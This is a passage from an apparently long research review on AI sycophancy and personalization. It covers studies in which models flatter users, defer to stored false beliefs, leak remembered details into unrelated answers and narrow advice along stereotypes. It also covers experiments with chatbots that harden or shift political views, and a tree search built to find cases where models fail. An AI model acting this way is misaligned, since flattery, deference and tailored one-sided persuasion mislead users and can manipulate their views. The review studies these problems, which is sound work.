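Training a third copy on answers that put protecting patients first would show whether the particular value matters. If this copy lost as much safety as the autonomy copy, the cause would more likely be the one-sidedness of the answers than the value they favor. A fourth copy could be trained on a random mix of the two kinds of one-sided answer, to test whether contradiction between answers itself reduces safety.

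Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a similar design to study tone in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the answers in 1,617 conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on them. The models' error rates on factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. They also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so an experiment on values would need to measure factual accuracy and discretion as well as refusals.

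## Tests of whether remembered facts and beliefs bend a model's answers

An echo chamber forms when the assistant's answers move toward the user's opinions and those opinions then harden. Tests of models can examine only the first step. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an answer can move, either of which can occur without the other. *Agreement sycophancy* means affirming or flattering the user more than the case warrants, such as telling the nurse she was right to snap at a colleague when she wasn't. *Perspective sycophancy* means framing a subject too much from the user's viewpoint, such as describing vaccine mandates purely as coercion because she sees them that way.

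### Personal advice after two weeks of conversation

Most earlier tests of sycophancy used short exchanges with no history. Jain and colleagues collected real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 US colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model. Their politics ranged from very liberal to very conservative. Each student sent about 90 queries, on subjects such as coursework, food, travel and health.

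The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" They adapted the accounts from a Reddit forum where readers judge the writer's behavior, and chose only cases in which the readers had blamed the writer. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

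Each model answered without any history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that summarized those conversations. The last two columns show the percentage-point change from the first.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
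| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, because they come from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. The effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore larger than a 45% increase. The model found no fault in 30% of its answers without history and in roughly 75% with a memory profile.

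This result is evidence against the common view, which links excessive agreement to personalizing a model to a user's values. The conflicts concerned matters like eating habits and travel, not politics. The size of the effect did not differ significantly with the students' political views or, in the two models for which the researchers measured it, with how well the model understood the students' personalities.

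Some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations, matched in length to each student's own, raised the rate of agreement by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Jain suggests in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. If so, removing the nurse's opinions from a long history might not stop the assistant from taking her side in a quarrel.

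The large effect of memory profiles is harder to interpret, because the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer and the full conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have influenced the models more than the information about the user. The profiles also mixed facts and opinions, so the study can't show that facts alone would have had the same effect. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because long histories sometimes made the model produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations for that model. GPT 5.1's results show that the effect is not inevitable.

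### Political explanations

To test for perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, taxes and immigration. Each student saw two answers per subject in random order, one written with the student's conversation history and one without it. Students rated how closely each answer reflected their own political views, from 1 ("very dissimilar") to 4 ("very similar").

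On average, the history made no significant difference. But the researchers also had each model guess the student's politics from the conversations, and the student graded the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each additional point of accuracy was associated with ratings 0.20 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 0.12 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini's. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess would thus correspond to a rating 0.40 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini.

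This supports the common view, since the answers moved toward the student's politics only when the model could identify them. An assistant whose only information about the nurse is that she works nights has little basis for slanting an answer about taxes in her favor.

However, the effect is modest on a scale that spans three points. The question also let the model choose which policy to explain, and choosing one the reader likes is less serious than misdescribing one. Part of the association may come from the students rather than the models. A student who rates generously would score both the guess and the answers highly, with or without a history. The regression has no separate term for this, so some of that generosity would appear as an effect of the model's understanding.

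The models could often infer students' political views from conversations that were mostly about other subjects. Students rated Claude Sonnet 4's guess at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%. The condition for perspective sycophancy is therefore easy to meet, even when an assistant has saved no statement of the user's values. The study did not test memory profiles on the political questions, so it doesn't show whether a profile containing only the user's circumstances would be enough.

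### Cases selected because models fail on them

The highest failure rates come from PersistBench, in which Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 invented cases, each pairing a question with 4 to 16 memories. Of these, 200 test for *cross-domain leakage*, where a remembered fact from one area of life wrongly shapes an answer about another. Another 200 test for sycophancy toward a stored belief, and in the remaining 100 the model should use the memories. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy.

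These are not estimates of how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because a program searched for cases that make models fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question and some memories, three models answered, and another model scored how badly they failed. Gemini then wrote variations, and the program pursued the most promising ones. In the standard form of this method, called Monte Carlo tree search, the program repeatedly picks the variation with the highest value of

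w + √2 · √(ln N / n),

where w is the average score that the variation and its descendants have earned so far, n is how often the program has tried it, and N is how often it has tried the case from which the variation came. Here a high score meant a bad failure. The first term favors cases that have already made models fail, and the second gives neglected cases a chance.

The researchers then tested the top-ranked leakage cases on three new models and the top-ranked sycophancy cases on three models, one of which had already been used in the search. People also discarded any cases that seemed unnatural. Of 875 candidate leakage cases, 251 remained after the tests on further models and the removal of near-duplicates. Each case may well be realistic, but the search doesn't measure how often a real user would meet one. Pulipaka and colleagues nevertheless say that the sycophancy cases approximate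 the risk in deployed products.

The scoring also raises the rates, because a model fails a leakage or sycophancy case if any one of its three answers fails. If only one answer per case is counted, the median failure rate is 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy, based on the paper's figures. The table shows some of the three-answer results, except in the last column, where each model had one attempt.

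| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o rarely leaked irrelevant memories into its answers, perhaps because it made little use of memories at all. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, using nearly all the helpful memories and leaking irrelevant ones in only 18% of cases. But it deferred to the user's stored beliefs in 87.5% of the sycophancy cases, so a model can be good at recognizing irrelevant facts and still go along with a user's opinions.

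People can disagree about whether an answer defers to the user. In one case, the user is writing a book called "Cosmic Signature Alignment", which claims that the planets determine whether couples are compatible. The user asks which signs of conflict a chapter about two partners should explain. A model that lists planetary angles is endorsing astrology, but it may also have correctly identified which book the chapter is for. In another case, a lead engineer who dislikes daily meetings asks for a proposal for a team's workflow. Leaving out daily meetings would be sycophantic if the engineer wanted an impartial view, but sensible if the engineer wanted a draft to send.

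The scoring guide is also strict, since an answer fails if it presents the user's belief as just as legitimate as the consensus. This is reasonable for astrology but less so for a moral question on which informed people disagree.

Two control experiments show that the memories caused most of the failures. Without memories, five of the models failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average. When the researchers swapped in memories from other cases, sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. PersistBench measures agreement with a particular stored belief, and unrelated memories contain no belief about the question, so the swap could miss a general increase in agreeableness. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding by Jain and colleagues that unrelated text can make a model more agreeable.

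### Beliefs and circumstances within one benchmark

PersistBench also gives the sycophancy rate for each category of memory, averaged over all 18 models.

| Category | Cases | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 4 | 98.6% |
| Identity | 31 | 96.1% |
| Professional | 81 | 93.1% |
| Cultural | 27 | 93.0% |
| Ideological | 40 | 92.8% |
| Health | 17 | 88.9% |

Every case in the table includes a false belief or a very strong opinion. A "professional" case involves an opinion about work, like the engineer's view of meetings, and a "health" case involves an opinion about health rather than a diagnosis. The table therefore compares beliefs about different subjects and doesn't test whether models defer more to beliefs than to circumstances. Models deferred slightly more in professional cases than in ideological ones, but for this reason that result doesn't contradict the common view. It suggests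 that models defer to opinions about fabrics and meetings about as readily as to ideological ones. The small differences between categories mean little, because most models failed nearly every case and the financial category has only four cases.

In some of these cases, the user's circumstances lend authority to an opinion. The memories in 35 of the 200 cases mention the user's expertise, such as the engineer's 15 years of experience. Models failed 92.0% of these cases, compared with 92.4% of those built around a plainly stated belief. The nurse's job might similarly lead an assistant to treat her opinion of vaccines as expert testimony.

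The leakage cases come closer to the comparison needed to test the common view, because they include both remembered facts and remembered beliefs. A user with conservative Christian beliefs asks for help with a story about a young musician, and models turn the advice toward moral lessons. Another, who once nearly drowned, asks for documentaries about the deep sea and gets a warning about their fear of deep water. Pulipaka and colleagues classify the first as "belief and identity injection", a type with a failure rate of 52.7%. The second is leakage through a shared word, "deep", a type with a failure rate of 50.5%. The other rates they discuss range from 45.1% to 52.5%.

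Stored beliefs leaked only slightly more often than other memories. This is weak evidence that the two kinds are alike, because the search tuned each case separately to make models fail, which would tend to even out the rates. The highest leakage rate between any two topics was 61%, from educational and formative experiences into questions about health. Those memories are mostly about things that happened to the user, not the user's commitments.

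One case suggests that a user's circumstances can affect a model's political answers. A user asks where the line lies between a compassionate safety net and a culture of dependency. The memories say that the user often lends rent money to a brother, Kevin, who quit a stable job to become a musician. Models mentioned Kevin in their answers. The memories include the user's judgment that Kevin's choice was irresponsible but don't mention welfare policy, so a rule against storing political views wouldn't exclude them.

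### Narrower advice and slanted judgments

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports results for 13 models on a set of tests called PRISK. Each invented user has a profile with ten entries. Nine describe circumstances, such as age, occupation, income, health and current emotion, and the tenth is a free-text preference. The user also has a memory of invented past conversations. Models answered with neither, with one, or with both, and the researchers looked for three kinds of change:

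- *Irrelevant personalization* means bringing up personal details that the question doesn't need. When a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared it with crime statistics.
- *Preference narrowing* means leaving out useful suggestions. The researchers pooled the suggestions that a model gave to 50 different users, had a model mark which were useful to each user, and counted how many of those the user actually received.
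- *Sycophantic bias* covers agreement with users who are plainly in the wrong and judgments that lean toward the user's stated preference.

The table gives average scores out of 100, where a lower score means a larger change in the model's behavior.

| Information supplied | Avoiding irrelevant details | Useful suggestions included | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
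| Memory only | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Profile only | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Profile and memory | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

On average, the profile worsened results more than the memory did on all three measures, but models differed widely. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 97.3 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7.

The results on narrowing matter most for the common view because they resemble a filter bubble based on users' circumstances. On one question, about ways to earn extra income, models steered users aged 22 or under toward online surveys and small digital tasks, and women toward selling crafts. They were less likely to suggest consulting to people in poor physical health. If the nurse asked this question, an assistant that remembered her diabetes might never mention consulting, whatever her views on mandates, although it would suit someone with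 her experience.

This breakdown covers a single question and compares dozens of possible suggestions, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A shorter list can also be a better one. But the pattern follows familiar stereotypes, and the people affected would have trouble noticing it because they wouldn't see the suggestions that were left out. Annotators rated the usefulness of answers at 4.6 out of 5 without personal information and 4.3 with a profile and memory, even though the share of useful suggestions had roughly halved.

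In tests of slanted judgments, by contrast, the content of the user's preference evidently determined the direction of the slant. The stated preference was often philosophical. For example, when a user who favored scientific realism asked about the influence of Paul Feyerabend, a critic of the idea that science follows one method, Gemini 2.5 Pro played down his importance. When the researchers reversed users' preferences, 94.8% of the responses flipped. The researchers seem to have drawn these questions from ones that had already produced sycophantic answers, so the figure does not measure how often slanting occurs.

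### The comparison that none of these studies makes

None of the three studies adds circumstances and values separately while keeping everything else the same. PRISK has the right kind of design because it tests two ingredients alone and together, but they are a profile and a memory, and the profile contains both circumstances and a preference. Reversing the preference tests the effect of replacing one opinion with another, not of replacing an opinion with a circumstance.

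For the nurse, such a test would need four memories of equal length: one with neutral filler, one with her job and diabetes, one with her belief about medical decisions, and one with both. Let S₀₀, S₁₀, S₀₁ and S₁₁ be the shares of sycophantic answers that they produce, in that order. Her circumstances alone then add S₁₀ − S₀₀, and her values alone add S₀₁ − S₀₀. The extra effect of having both is

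S₁₁ − S₁₀ − S₀₁ + S₀₀.

A positive result would mean that the two kinds of information reinforce each other, for example because her job makes her opinion seem expert. The test needs the filler and an identical instruction to personalize, because Jain and colleagues found that unrelated text can raise agreement and suspect that the instruction does too. Researchers would also need to score agreement and perspective separately, since existing evidence suggests that values affect perspective more than circumstances do, while agreement may rise with either.

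### Why filtering by relevance helps less with beliefs

Attempts to fix these problems give some indirect evidence that facts and beliefs bend answers in different ways. Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose which memories to pass on for each question. Average leakage across five models fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed, probably because an opinion about the subject of a question is relevant to it. A filter would rightly drop the nurse's belief about medical decisions when the question is about meals, but would keep it when the question is about mandates.

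A cruder filter, which passed on only memories very close in meaning to the question, did reduce sycophancy, from 88% to 14% at its strictest setting. But at that setting, models also failed to use helpful memories in 97% of cases.

PRISK shows a similar difference. Asking models to consider first whether the personal information was necessary raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 21.5 to 81.0, but its score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0. The share of useful suggestions it included rose from 22.1% to 36.3%, still about half the share it included without personal information. This narrowing of suggestions therefore also persisted, even though a user's circumstances can cause it. The user's age and health are relevant to advice about work, so a model has reason to use them and may still draw the wrong conclusion.

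A prompt can include instructions on how to use a belief as well as a test of whether it is relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues ran an automated search for a better prompt, which produced one that instructed models never to treat a user's subjective beliefs as fact and to acknowledge several viewpoints where reasonable people disagree. It reduced sycophancy while preserving much of the benefit of memory, but mainly in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick still often deferred to stored beliefs.

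## Experiments on what agreeable or tailored chatbots do to people's views

An assistant can slant an answer toward the nurse's opinion without changing that opinion. She may already know the arguments or give little weight to a machine's agreement. To find out whether people's views harden, researchers have to let people talk to chatbots and measure what they think afterwards.

The phrase "echo chamber" combines three claims:

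- *One-sided answers*: the assistant mostly gives users arguments for what they already think.
- *Hardened views*: the users become more extreme or more certain as a result.
- *A divided society*: groups with opposing views move further apart.

Jain and colleagues measured one-sidedness in political explanations. Experiments with people can test whether their views harden. Views can harden in *extremity*, which is how far someone's position lies from the middle of a scale, or in *certainty*, which is how sure they are of it. The nurse could become surer that she is right without opposing mandates more strongly.

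### Chatbots with instructions to agree

The most direct evidence that agreeable chatbots harden people's views comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that either had no special instructions, was instructed to affirm the participant's perspective, or was instructed to question it. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

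Talking with the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while talking with the disagreeable ones made them less so. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

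In the third experiment, some chatbots presented facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views became, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment. Removing flattery from an assistant might therefore do little to keep views from hardening. An assistant with a neutral tone could still entrench the nurse's opposition to mandates by selecting facts that support it.

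Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied 557 people trying to discover a hidden rule, a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In the classic version, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 may guess that the rule is "even numbers rising by two". Examples such as 8, 10, 12 fit both this guess and the real rule, which is any rising sequence. A chatbot that supplies only such examples leaves the mistake hidden without saying anything false. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to seek confirmation.

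Rathje and colleagues instructed the agreeable chatbots in their experiments to agree. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the same experiments found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, and the instructed models changed attitudes only in some cases. An assistant that remembers the nurse's opinion and has instructions to reflect it would be somewhere between the standard and instructed models. Participants also gave their ratings just before and after a brief conversation, so the experiments provide little evidence about how long a change lasts.

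### Being told you were right

Agreeable chatbots can harden people's views on personal conflicts as well as on political and moral questions. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either affirmed what they had done or did not. People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 1 point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point (10%) lower.

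The effects were larger in two experiments in which another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict and read a single reply, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about their own conflicts. Affirming replies raised participants' ratings of being in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply significantly changed these effects. An exploratory analysis in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that willingness to repair fell partly because the affirming chatbots were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

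These chatbots needed an account of an event but no information about the user's values. If the nurse describes an argument over swapping shifts, an assistant can convince her that her colleague was at fault without knowing her politics. This is evidence that personalization to values isn't the only kind that can harden views.

However, the size of the effect depends on the comparison. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the comparison chatbot agreed with the consensus that the user was wrong, so part of the gap between the groups may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from affirmation making them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study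 of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no chatbot, and the rest discussed personal topics every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging one. The agreeable chatbot did not make people more certain of their perspectives than the neutral one did. It had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how favorably people compared themselves with the average person. This last result differs from Rathje and colleagues' finding, perhaps because the studies used different topics and comparison conditions.

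The agreeable chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their real social interactions, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They still spent about as much time with others. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the study can't show whether an assistant that remembered three weeks of someone's troubles would have a stronger effect.

### Choices after talking to an ordinary chatbot

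Most people use assistants that have no special instructions to flatter them. Conlon and Schwardmann tested how such an assistant affects people's decisions in an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and deciding whether to support a public policy. Each participant completed ten of the tasks. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none, and then made a decision.

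Let ȳ_up be the average choice of people who first leaned toward a higher answer, and ȳ_down the average choice of those who leaned toward a lower one. The researchers define polarization as the gap

P = ȳ_up − ȳ_down,

and the effect of the chatbot is P with a conversation minus P without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people inclined to share $100 give away $60 on average and people inclined to keep it give away $10. If the averages after a conversation are $55 and $15, the gap has shrunk from $50 to $40, and the effect is −$10.

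The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought participants' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations on average. It significantly reduced the gap in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened it in only one. The more sycophantic version reduced polarization less, but it did not significantly widen the gap compared with no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would increase polarization.

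So one-sided answers do not always harden views. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot also giving participants useful information they had not considered, which outweighed its slant. Their explanation fits the finding that the conversation improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

Participants did, however, become more confident that they had made the best decision, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in tasks without one. Greater confidence is reasonable when accuracy also improves, but in matters of taste or morality nobody can check whether it is justified. The nurse might moderate her position on mandates after a conversation and feel surer of the new position than she did of the old one.

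People probably had weaker opinions about many of these tasks than the nurse has about mandates, and weak opinions are easier to change with new information. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, which weakens this objection somewhat. But choosing how to divide money with a stranger still differs greatly from holding a commitment that one has defended for years.

The studies' findings also appear to conflict on how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% chose the agreeable one over the neutral and challenging ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was already fairly agreeable, so both results would make sense if people like agreement only up to a point.

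### Chatbots that share the user's politics

An assistant that reflects a user's values will often take the user's side. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes on the rich or quotas for women in leadership, with a GPT-5 model that argued for or against it. People rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed with them.

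This is the opposite of what the echo chamber argument predicts, and it shows that people can misjudge how persuasive a chatbot is. But part of the result may be regression to the mean. People who give an unusually strong answer in one survey tend to give a milder one in the next, whatever happens in between. That drift would look like persuasion by the model that disagreed, and the experiment had no control group without a chatbot to measure it.

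Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party and its opinion independently. The 1,983 American participants each chose an issue and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 then presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and agreed or disagreed with their position over up to four exchanges. Of these four combinations, the chatbot that shared the participant's party and agreed with their position is the closest to an assistant personalized to values.

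Participants' positions did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the conversations did affect how they felt about the parties. Kim and colleagues measured the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with participants who talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, the gap was 3.1 points smaller for those who talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, and 5.3 points smaller for those who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them. At least four weeks later, these differences were no longer significant.

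Again, the study had no group without a conversation, so it cannot show whether the agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party increased hostility or merely failed to reduce it. But it does show that a chatbot can change how people feel about opponents without changing their policy views. If the nurse came to dislike people who support mandates, a study that measured only opinions on mandates would not detect it.

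People can recognize when a chatbot shares their political leanings. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants placed a politically matched chatbot closer to their own views than an opposed one. Recognizing the match may not protect them, since participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered agreeable chatbots unbiased.

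Users can also make answers one-sided by choosing what to ask. An early study, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), examined selective searching with chatbots that shared or opposed the user's view. Eder and colleagues cite research on such "generative echo chambers" as evidence that AI can reinforce views people already hold. If the nurse asks only about the harms of mandates, even an assistant with no memory of her will mostly tell her about harms, so limiting personalization would not help.

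### Persuasion that uses a person's circumstances

Facts about a person's life can help a chatbot change that person's mind in whichever direction its operator chooses. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), described by Eder and colleagues, people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had the participant's sociodemographic details. With those details, it was 81.7% more likely than a human opponent to increase the participant's agreement.

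That figure combines GPT-4's advantage over a person with the advantage of a tailored argument over a general one. If GPT-4 was already the better debater, the figure overstates what the personal details added. Sociodemographic details can include party affiliation as well as age, education and work, in which case they also give some information about a person's values.

Other studies report smaller benefits from tailoring. Eder and colleagues cite research by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, which found that political advertisements were only slightly more persuasive when they matched a person's personality. In their own experiment, matching an outgoing or reserved model to the participant's personality made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

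*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared a tailored conversation with a fixed text. One group of Americans discussed immigration with GPT-4o, which was given their initial opinion and tried to move them toward the middle. A second group read the chatbot's list of arguments without any tailoring, and a third talked to people who had the same list and could earn a $1 bonus for succeeding. All three reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them.

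These results differ partly because the studies compare tailoring with a human opponent, a generic advertisement or a well-prepared list of arguments, which are not equally hard to beat. Walter's list already contained arguments for people on both sides, so readers could find the relevant ones themselves. The studies also used different information about people to tailor the messages. Knowing that someone is outgoing may help a chatbot choose its tone, but it is little help in choosing an argument that would matter to them.

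The nurse's circumstances could matter much more. An assistant arguing for mandates could dwell on how an infection might affect someone with diabetes, while one arguing against them could describe her losing the only hospital job within an hour's drive. Both arguments are relevant to her, and an honest adviser might mention both. But an assistant that used only one could push her toward a conclusion without learning her values, and she might mistake its selectiveness for personal attention. Tailoring to circumstances therefore carries a risk here too, though of manipulation rather than an echo chamber.

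### Using a belief to argue against it

Knowing what someone believes can also help a chatbot challenge it. Costello and colleagues (2024) showed that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and Eder and colleagues describe the reduction as durable. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) explains that the chatbot used counterarguments tailored to the person. Someone writing a general rebuttal has to guess which evidence a believer finds convincing, but a chatbot can respond to the reasons the person has given it.

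Walter's other experiment applied this approach to politics. 811 Americans rated their opinion on US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale and then talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version tried to persuade them to choose the midpoint, using arguments suited to the side they were on. It reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with the other version. The difference was still significant about a month later in a follow-up survey, which Walter disguised as an unrelated study to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researcher wanted.

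Both versions knew the participant's opinion. Walter calls the comparison chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make participants feel validated and leave with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". The experiment is therefore close to a direct comparison between using a stored value to reinforce it and using it to challenge it. The 20-point difference could partly reflect views hardening in the comparison group, so it may overstate how much the persuasive chatbot moderated views by itself.

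A chatbot's manner may influence how people respond when it challenges their views. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,035 American adults talked to chatbots designed to moderate extreme views. Active listening by the chatbot made participants warmer toward opponents, more intellectually humble and more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

Chatbots can change minds for partisan ends just as easily. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris. After about six minutes, it had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot that instead moves everyone toward the midpoint of a scale could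 talk people out of well-founded views as well as badly founded ones, because the midpoint is not always the right answer.

A rule against storing values would prevent an assistant from using them either to reinforce a user's views or to challenge them. If the nurse believed a false rumor about a vaccine, an assistant that remembered her reasons could address them the next time the subject came up, whereas one without memory would have to start again. She might not welcome this, since people in several of these studies preferred chatbots that agreed with them.

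### From individual views to a divided society

None of these experiments can show that assistants make a society more divided. Most measure the effect of a single conversation, and when researchers followed up, the effects varied in how long they lasted. The moderation in Walter's Ukraine experiment lasted about a month, while Kim and colleagues found that changes in feelings toward the parties had mostly disappeared after a similar period.

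How long an effect lasts determines how much repeated conversations could add up to. Suppose each conversation makes someone's view more extreme by a points, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated change remains by the next conversation. After many conversations, the total change approaches

a + aρ + aρ² + … = a / (1 − ρ).

If each conversation had a 1-point effect and 90% of the accumulated effect remained at the next conversation, the total would build up to 10 points. If only 20% remained, the total would never exceed 1.25 points. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every conversation has the same effect, which is doubtful once the user has heard all the arguments. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly rather than building up. But that study concerned personal advice, and the political experiments did not repeat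 the conversations over weeks.

Individuals can become more extreme without society becoming more divided. Suppose every assistant favored mandates, and conversations raised support by 1 point among supporters and 2 points among opponents. The nurse's colleagues who already support mandates would become more extreme, but the gap between them and her would shrink by 1 point. The gap would be most likely to widen if assistants pushed people in opposite directions, as personalization to values might do.

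People may pass on what a chatbot tells them, but comparisons between people who use one and people who do not normally assume that a conversation affects only the person who has it. A nurse, for example, may repeat an assistant's arguments at work, where her colleagues could adopt them or talk her out of them. Friends and relatives can correct much of what a flattering assistant gets wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that people may turn to them less. In an experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further. These differences were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

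Researchers assign people to chatbots at random, while users choose their own assistants and decide when to consult them. People who most want agreement could therefore seek out the most agreeable products. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this in their experiment. Participants did not ask for the chatbot more often in tasks where it pushed people apart, and it reduced polarization more among those who used AI at least weekly than among others. But participants could not choose between assistants with different politics.

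A better test would give some whole communities, such as towns or hospitals, an assistant that adapts to users' values, and give others one that does not. Researchers would follow everyone in those communities for months, including people who never use the assistant, because some of the effect would reach them through other people.

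## What deployed products and their records show

Most experiments with chatbots last a few minutes, but a commercial assistant may keep users' conversations for years. Public records from a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI show in unusual detail what can happen to those conversations, including ones that users thought they had deleted.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI in a federal court in New York, seeking ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence. In January 2025, they asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve all of the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused, but she asked why the company could not separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that users wanted these chats deleted and that many privacy laws provided for such deletion.

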